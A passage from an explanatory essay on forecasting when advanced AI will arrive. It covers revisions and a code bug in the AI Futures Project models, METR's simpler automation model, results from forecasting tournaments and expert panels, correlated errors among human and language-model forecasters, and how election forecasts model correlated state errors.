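| 10% less time than the last | spring 2028 | summer 2027 |
| the same time | spring 2031 | late 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | early 2039 | early 2031 |

Doublings that keep getting shorter have an odd property. The time needed for all the doublings that could ever happen is finite:

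4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month or a trillion years. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. The physicist also objected that the 10% was a single number with no range around it and little evidence behind it.

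Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 reward. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found the critic's alternative less plausible. Their main argument for a speedup is that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks feels much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. By this argument, an AI that starts from a tiny horizon should get a lower chance of speeding up, which the 15-nanosecond test did not account for. They also thought it better to estimate an important effect by judgment than to omit it for lack of data.

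Nobody had good evidence for 10%, but a constant doubling time is also a guess about the shape of the curve. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. The revision made speeding up more likely at longer horizons and replaced the fixed 10% with a range, which moved each method's median by only a month. Which of the three curves is right matters much more, at least for someone who thinks the required horizon is long. The simulation includes that uncertainty by picking a curve in each run.

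### Mistakes that every run shares

The May revision had a bigger effect through its correction to diminishing returns on software research, which the April model had handled too simply. This correction moved the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 months in the gaps method. With the other changes, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps method. The late end of his interval for the time-horizon method moved from 2039 to 2052.

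Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in their code. Their model assumes that AI speeds up research more and more as it approaches the level of a superhuman coder. For a speed-up that starts at 1.1 times and ends at 8.5 times, the formula they intended gives 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The bug changed the model's median forecast by about nine months.

More runs could not have revealed either problem, because every run uses the same formulas. An 80% interval from such a simulation is conditional on the model being right.

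### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the April forecast with a more detailed one, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which follows AI research through three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose good research directions (a skill the group calls research taste), and finally improves itself without human help. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this AI will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for longer tasks becoming easier to learn.

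*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the April forecast did. It attributes the change more to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence about AI, so most of the shift was a correction to the earlier model's structure.

Lifland did not fully trust the new dates either. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly in case the model had unknown flaws or AI companies ran short of data, and the 90th percentile to 2085. He had made a similar correction in April 2025, when he put the superhuman coder at 2030 although the model gave December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

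The AI Futures Project published a record of its authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

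Over a longer period the dates moved much further, and in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. A forecaster whose median moves that far should have very wide intervals, as Lifland now does.

### A simpler model with independent inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR found that changing only one of them, which governs whether time-horizon doublings get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and no time horizons. It models the share of AI research work that AI can do. If that share is f and people are the bottleneck on the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating 99% of the work makes it 100 times as fast. The median run reaches 99%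 automation in late 2032.

METR drew the eight inputs independently. Only two matter much: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much better AI must get before it can take over a further share of the work. METR wrote that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

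Two inputs to a timeline model, how hard improvements are to find and how quickly AI takes over the research, may well be correlated. If AI research is full of tasks that are harder than they look, improvements will be harder to find and AI will take over the work more slowly. The chance that both inputs fall in the slowest tenth of their ranges is 1% if they are independent and nearly 5% if their correlation is 0.7. The chance that both fall in the fastest tenth rises by the same amount, so a model with this correlation would also assign more probability to dates well before 2032.

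METR also used the same growth paths for computing power and research staff in every run. Until 2029, computing power grows 2.6-fold each year and staff numbers double each year. Both depend on investors continuing to spend. If funding dried up in 2027, both paths would be wrong at once, and none of the simulated dates allows for that. METR's written warning about hitting a wall covers some of this, but a reader who sees only the spread of dates will miss it.

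### The 2026 update

By mid-2026 the AI Futures group was unhappy with relying on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

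In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 times and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20 times, when he expects an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028.

Two of those three inputs rest partly on surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated their own uplift. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. The group suspected that the employees were overestimating, but pointed out that a constant exaggeration wouldn't distort the doubling time. That is true if they exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor throughout. If the exaggeration grew as the product improved, the estimates of present uplift and its growth rate are both too high, and both errors make the forecast date too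 early. For example, lowering present uplift to 1.5 times adds 5 months to the forecast, and lengthening the doubling time to seven months adds about 8, but making both changes adds about 15.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date, although all three use the same model of compute, staff and research. A co-author, however, thought the model's probabilities for an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident, and he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Overall, the group's dates became slightly earlier. The forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so their ranges exclude any slowdown that governments or companies might choose.

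### Is the model's form the largest shared error?

The revisions give a rough way to compare sources of error.

| What changed | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Replacing Jurkovic's inputs with FutureSearch's in the April gaps method | 5 years later |
| May 2025 changes to the April model | 15 to 18 months later |
| Correcting the bug | about 9 months later |
| December 2025 rebuild | 3 to 5 years later |
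| Updating the inputs of Davidson's older model | from 2040 to around 2030 |

The last row covers researcher Tom Davidson's model, which predicted AGI from the amount of computing power needed to train it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and that new data on them brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is the largest change in the table, and it came from two inputs that were wrong in the same direction. A simulation that sampled these inputs independently would have underestimated the chance of both errors occurring together.

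A model's form isn't always its largest source of error, but errors in form are harder to see than errors in inputs. Disagreement about inputs shows up when people enter their own numbers, while everyone who uses the same model inherits its form. Modellers can also turn a structural assumption into an input. In April 2025, uncertainty about the shape of the curve was a choice between three options. By December it had become a parameter that the simulation could vary like any other, and that could move the date by two decades. Modellers can do this for any structural doubt they have thought of, and they can also combine rival models.

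Forecasters can't correlate stages they have failed to list. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are poor judges of what a task requires, so new gaps appear once AI closes the known ones. The reply partly agrees, noting that people once thought an AI would have to be as intelligent as a human to master chess. Lifland and Jurkovic did add a gap for anything they had missed, which Lifland estimated at 5.5 months, with an interval of 1 to 30 months. If the critic is right, that estimate is too short, and correlating the listed gaps with one another doesn't fix it.

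Unknown flaws can also make a model underestimate the chance of faster progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models how far AI software could improve once AI does the research. One input is how efficient that software could ultimately become, which the author estimated by interviewing people. After readers objected, the author agreed that the simulation's range for this input was much too narrow, and that a wider range would give more probability to very dramatic acceleration.

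Lifland's corrections for unknown flaws have all pushed his dates for automated coding later. The April model's mistakes support later dates, but Davidson's error was larger and in the opposite direction. A forecaster who distrusts a model because it may have unidentified flaws should also assign more probability to dates earlier than the model predicts.

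## Does agreement among forecasters make an AI forecast more reliable?

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his date for automated coding when three methods gave nearly the same answer. Most people react to agreement this way, sometimes rightly. Agreement is strong evidence when the forecasters would probably have disagreed if they had been wrong, but weak evidence when they rely on the same information and would all have made the same mistake.

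Suppose three forecasters each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and all three say yes to a question where either answer seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, yes is 93% likely. If all three took their answer from the same newsletter, yes is only 70% likely, because the second and third forecasts add no information. If they all follow the newsletter on half of all questions and work alone on the rest, yes is 76% likely, so most of the gain from agreement is lost.

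### What a pool gains from disagreement

Forecasters usually pool probabilities by taking the average or the median. To score a forecast, researchers often square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these squares over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity from 1994 to show what averaging gains:

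squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasters − average squared distance of the forecasters from the average forecast

If one forecaster says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The pooled forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If both had said 70%, the pool would have been exactly as accurate as either forecaster.

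A pooled forecast is more accurate than its typical member only to the extent that the members disagree, so a unanimous panel is no more accurate than any one of its members. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of AI forecasting systems, adding a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a pool more than adding a stronger one who repeats what is already in it.

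### Pushing the pool away from 50%

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose four forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the clues are independent, someone who knew all four would be at about 97%, because each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3 and (7/3)⁴ is about 30 to 1.

Some forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power. The right power depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

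| What the four forecasters know | Right power | Right probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four different clues | 4 | 97% |
| Two clues, each known to two people | 2 | 84% |
| One clue, known to everyone | 1 | 70% |

If forecasters all have the same clue, extremizing their shared 70% forecast by raising the odds to a power of 4 gives 97% for events that happen 70% of the time. If the clue is also misleading, such as a high benchmark score from an AI that saw the test questions during training, the right figure is below 70%, and extremizing moves the forecast further from it.

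Extremizing, which usually means raising the odds of the pooled forecast to a power, also assumes that the forecasters would have said 50% without their evidence. Suppose they would have said 10%, and four of them each have an independent clue that raises their estimate to 20%. The combined evidence would put the risk at 74%, but squaring the odds cuts the pooled forecast from 20% to 6%. Many estimates of the risk from AI are well below 50%, so extremizing lowers them regardless of the evidence. It would also raise a pooled forecast of 90% to 99%.

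People who build automated forecasters disagree about whether extremizing, which means pushing a forecast closer to 0% or 100%, helps. *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report by the forecasting website Metaculus on a 2026 tournament, lists extremizing as contested in a survey of the builders and adds that many of them can't test their methods extensively.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is one of the few large tests of AI forecasts. It brought together 169 people to answer 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which the organisers rewarded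 people for forecasting well and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

The forecasters shared evidence during the discussion, so agreement at the end would have been weaker evidence than agreement at the start. But the groups still disagreed. The median expert gave a 20% chance of some kind of global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

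By 2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. The first three rows are tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and comprehension of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
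| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, though the experts were less wrong. A pool of two groups that miss on the same side always lands between them, so mixing the superforecasters with the experts would only have made the experts' forecasts worse. Extremizing would have hurt both. Raising the odds on each question to a power of 2 cuts the superforecasters' average from 9.7% to about 2% and the experts' from 24.6% to about 14%. (The four results all depend on the same run of progress in AI, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests.)

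Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts forecast faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI scores may partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in their own subjects, as well as knowledge of AI.

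Across the tournament as a whole, taking the median of everyone's forecasts did improve accuracy, by about one standard deviation over the individual forecasters. The median may have slightly beaten a rule that assumed nothing would change, but it didn't clearly beat a rule that continued the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

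The scores also did not show whose view of the long-term danger to trust. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a person's estimate of existential risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

A later survey partly explains why so many careful forecasters missed in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Of the few dozen people who explained their answers, many argued, plausibly, that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because doing so would invite scrutiny. Some also expected the test to be hard and so didn't extend the existing trend. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that many people make for the same reason.

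### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047.

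These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 moves the date by which it is more likely than not from 2050 to about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The gap between the groups has nearly closed. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts, but in 2026 their median date is three years earlier than the experts'. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered twice, the rise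 can't come from a change in membership, which *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes is a concern with other pools.

The superforecasters moved towards the group that had been less wrong about AI, as good forecasters should. But both groups have watched the same AI systems improve, so their new agreement is not fully independent evidence. Both may also still be underestimating AI progress. The panel forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left.

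The median dates also hide how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the date of AGI follows the same pattern, a range that includes both sources of variation should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

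The wording of the AGI question also makes the answers less independent. It asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so panelists are forecasting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 might reasonably answer 2040 if they expect their colleagues to be slow to admit it. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report on the panel after a critic found an error in how it had presented the answers to a question of this kind.

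### Are the methods independent?

Forecasters who use different methods can also agree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that "multiple independent forecasting approaches" have moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this consistency strengthens the evidence for earlier dates, but say that all the methods have serious limitations.

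| Method | How its median date for AGI moved | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | From 2060 (asked in 2022) to 2047 (asked in 2023) | Researchers' impressions of recent AI systems |
| Forecasts on Metaculus | From about 2070 (in 2020) to about 2033 (early 2026) | News and model releases, and an easier definition of AGI |
| Models based on computing power | From about 2050 (in 2020) to around 2030 with newer data | Trends in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms |

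Sarma and colleagues also discuss evidence from trends in benchmark scores and METR's time horizons, and from the more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies are investing in AI infrastructure.

These methods draw on much of the same evidence. Survey respondents and Metaculus users revise their forecasts after the same model releases. Epoch AI and METR publish much of the data on computing power and time horizons that timeline models use and other forecasters read. The institute's panel includes a question about METR's test. The trends are also linked, since more computing power is one reason benchmark scores rise. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that treating investment as evidence is circular, because the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts.

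As further support, the review cites an "independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence", but RAND also published that assessment, so "independent" may be a loose description. A second reading of the same evidence can catch mistakes in the first, but it can't reveal a problem with the evidence.

The methods also share assumptions. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue, though they note that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could stop them. Any of these would make the dates from surveys, markets and models all too early. If AI companies are making big unpublished improvements to their algorithms, every method that relies on public data will instead give dates that are too late.

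Forecasters also share habits. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. The researchers surveyed in 2023 said 2047, and the median expert on the 2026 panel said 2050, both 24 years ahead. This may be a coincidence, since the two surveys defined AGI differently, but if it isn't, the experts' agreement comes partly from how people answer such questions.

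Agreement among forecasting methods is still evidence, because methods that share data can give different answers. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The methods also have different weaknesses. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that uncertainty can ruin a compute-based model without affecting a survey. Methods can also share an input without sharing an error. Forecasts of AGI may be moving together because AI is improving faster than people expected, and the tournament results support that explanation.

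Suppose three methods each have a 90% chance of moving their AGI forecast earlier if AGI is closer than people used to think, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds should become 75% sure that AGI is closer if one method's forecast moves earlier, and 96% sure if all three do and the methods are independent. But if 10 points of each method's 30% come from a single cause that would move all three at once, such as inflated benchmark scores, that 96% falls to 87%. The agreement then adds something to one method's evidence, but a good deal less than it would if the methods were independent.

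The evidence is stronger for the direction in which forecasts are moving than for any particular date, since the methods still give dates from about 2030 to about 2050. Differing definitions explain some of the gap. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

### One oracle with noise

Sarma and colleagues had language models from three companies draft their review, then checked and revised the text. They saw no pattern of AI errors biasing the analysis in one direction, but watched for blind spots the models might share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how similar such models' forecasting errors are.

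Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gave a probability for every question. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro says about 1.3.)

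The models were forecasting events that had already happened, so some may have seen the answers in their training data. When Spiro removed the 154 questions where this looked likely, the average correlation rose slightly, to 0.78.

The correlation between the models' errors on yes-or-no questions includes shared bad luck as well as shared mistakes. If a hundred people all correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, though none of them made a mistake. The crowd on Metaculus was much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of them. Even if all of the crowd's error was unavoidable luck, removing that luck leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' remaining errors, so the models share real mistakes too. Three models would then be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

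Citing earlier research, Spiro also compares the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The high correlations that Broomell and Budescu collected between experts' answers suggest that panels of specialists may be less independent than that.

### Newer models

Spiro's models are now old. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters in mid-2026, although the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. More accurate models could still share the same mistakes, and tests on newer models suggest that they do.

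In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the football World Cup before they were played. The correlation between the models' forecasts was 0.943. Pooling them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model, about a fifth of the 0.023 that models gained from searching the web. By the 1994 identity, pooling forecasts this similar adds almost nothing, though they might be similar just because every model judged the teams well.

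Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best combination of five AI forecasts on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They tested all 101 ways of drawing the five from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model that they had trained to forecast, with at most three from any one model.

The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the score fell by 1.7 points when Grok was unavailable and by 0.6 when the specially trained model was. Losing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. With so few questions, the ranking of these losses is more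 reliable than their exact sizes. All the models also used evidence collected in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own research.

In the 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them, with no clear difference between team sizes, and teams of more than ten did worse. Shared error isn't the only explanation, because weaker bots joined as the teams grew, but highly correlated forecasters would produce this pattern, in which the benefit stops growing after the second bot.

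The pattern also appears outside forecasting tournaments. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a vote can't identify which one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, found that models lean the same way even when they answer separately, without communicating.

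Giving the forecasters different material seems to help. The review of AI forecasting systems reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. It also reports that models given separate pieces of evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more than models that all read the same evidence.

### Have the models' errors spread to people?

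If forecasters consult AI before they answer, human crowds could pick up the models' shared errors. Spiro looked for such influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models are often right, and crowds move towards the truth as news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro found no measurable influence from the models.

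The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. Spiro estimates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also more skilled than most people who ask an AI for a forecast, and the site's forecast is a median, which a few copied answers would hardly change.

The models may have learned their errors from people. Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects and compared the models' average error in each with the crowd's. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' errors and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of a yes by 0.249 on average and the crowd by 0.250. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, but with five subjects and few questions in each, either result could be due to chance. If the early resemblance is real, an AI and a person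 who agree may be repeating a common belief, even if the person never consulted the AI.

People already use agreement between AI forecasters as a check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one AI system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Alexander was pleased, though he noted that the real test would have to wait until 2040. The close match shows that the answer wasn't a random fluke of one system, but it is much weaker evidence that 7% is right, since all three could draw on the same published research.

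For forecasts of AI itself, a shared tendency to predict dates that are too late would matter most. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict when scientific advances would happen, using advances from after the models' training data ended. Each model's predictions were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months. Part of this error comes from the test's design, because it included only advances that had happened by March 2026, and a sensible forecaster who didn't know this would put some of them later. But the human forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so a panel of people and AI models could agree on a date for AGI that is too late.

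## How can shared error be built into a forecast?

If six steps each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 12% if they are independent and 70% if they either all hold or all fail. A forecaster who thinks the true figure is between these can estimate it with several methods. Each method requires someone to judge how strongly the steps are linked, and the methods differ mainly in the form that judgment takes.

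### One error for every part

The most direct method is to add the shared error to the model as its own term and draw it once per simulation run. Wang did this in his 2016 election forecast with a single swing common to all states, but he made the swing too small.

For the six steps, take the log-odds of each one, which is the logarithm of its odds. Then let

log-odds of each step = 1.02 + u

where u is the same number for all six steps and comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. (The constant 1.02 keeps the average chance of each step at 70%.) In each run the computer draws u, turns the log-odds back into a probability and raises it to the sixth power. The average over many runs is 23%. A standard deviation of 1 means that about two times in three, the steps' common probability lies between 50% and 88%. Someone with twice as much shared doubt would set the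 standard deviation at 2 and the constant at 1.38, and get 36%.

The Economist's forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, which Gelman and two colleagues built for the magazine, used the same idea on a larger scale. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, describe a poll of one state with the equation

log-odds(θ) = μ + α + ζ + ξ

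Here θ is the chance that a person in the poll backs Joe Biden, the Democrat, over Trump. The term μ is real opinion in the state on that day. The term α collects leans that come from the polling firm, its way of interviewing, the kind of voter it samples and whether it adjusts for party. Noise peculiar to the poll goes into ζ, and ξ is an error that every poll of that state shares. The model draws the values of ξ for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. together:

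(ξ₁, …, ξ₅₁) ~ Normal(0, Σ)

Σ is a covariance matrix, a table that holds the size of each state's error and how closely each pair of errors moves together. A large entry for Michigan and Wisconsin means that when the polls miss in one state in a given run, they will usually miss in the other too.

Polls alone can't show the size of ξ, the error they share, during the campaign. If every poll in Wisconsin puts Biden at 53%, his true support may be 53% with no shared error or 51% with a shared error of 2 points. Telling these apart requires outside information, which in this model came from a forecast based on the economy, the president's approval and past results.

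Gelman checked how the model split the difference in *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a post from October 2020. He and his colleagues added 4 points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll and fitted the model again, and its estimate for the state rose by about 3 points. With that many polls, sampling noise hardly matters, and in the simplest model of this kind the estimate moves by the fraction

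variance of the doubt about opinion / (variance of the doubt about opinion + variance of the shared error)

where the doubt about opinion is what remains before anyone looks at the polls. A fraction of three quarters means that this doubt has three times the variance of the shared error. Without ξ, the estimate would have moved by nearly the full 4 points.

### Where the correlations come from

For 50 states, the covariance matrix Σ has 1,275 separate entries, one for each state and one for each of the 1,225 pairs of states. Americans elect a president every four years, so even a century of good polling would give only 25 observations of each pair. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021) write in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* that there was "nothing like the amount of data available" to estimate such a matrix from results alone, so the modellers knew they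 would need strong assumptions.

A July 2020 draft, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, lists those assumptions. Heidemanns and his colleagues began with the correlations between states' past results and between traits such as education. They replaced every negative correlation with zero, then added a constant to every entry in the matrix so that all states would tend to move together. They tuned the details until the swings looked reasonable, and used a rescaled copy of the matrix for the polling errors. Reusing the matrix also assumes that states whose voters change their minds together are states where pollsters make the same mistakes, which may not be true.

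The modellers got the correlations wrong at first. A few weeks after the launch, their forecast gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which seemed too high to them and to outside critics, including Silver. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) report in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that the team then found bugs in its code and raised the correlations between states. Biden's chance fell to 98%, which doubled Trump's from 1% to 2%.

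By late October, Biden's chance of winning the popular vote was above 99% again, and his chance of winning the Electoral College was 95%. Gelman suspected that the bell curve was making the forecast overconfident. A tied popular vote was then about three standard deviations from the forecast. A bell curve gives Biden 99.9% at that distance, while a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows more large misses, gives him 98%. The team had compared the two curves in the summer, when Biden's chance was around 85%, and kept the bell curve because it was simpler and the choice made little difference. The choice matters much more when the forecast is close to certainty, and Gelman wished they had chosen the t-distribution.

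More data can replace some of the assumptions. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, estimated how states were linked in the 2024 election from polls, economic data and daily prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on each state's result. On 25 October their model gave Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. Setting the correlations between states to zero, while keeping each state's probability the same, raised his chance to 96.8% and cut Harris's from about 16% to about 3%. The prices reflect only how traders believed the states were linked, though, and traders can share a mistake as easily as pollsters can.

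### How a fix can go wrong

FiveThirtyEight also allowed for correlated errors in 2020 and published 40,000 simulated election maps. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman sorted the maps by whether Trump won a given state and counted how often Trump also won another.

| State Trump wins or loses | Other state | Correlation of vote shares | Trump's chance in the other state if he loses the first | If he wins the first |
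|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 0.81 | 6% | 61% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 0.43 | 13% | 39% |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 0.03 | 80% | 58% |
| Washington | Mississippi | -0.42 | 90% | 31% |

The Wisconsin row looks sensible, but the New Jersey rows don't. New Jersey is safely Democratic, so if Trump had won it, the polls would almost certainly have been wrong everywhere or the whole country would have swung towards him. Alaska, which already leaned his way, should then have become safer for him, but his chance of winning it drops from 80% to 58%. That drop is too large to be a fluke of the random draws, because Trump won New Jersey in about 400 maps, or 1% of the total.

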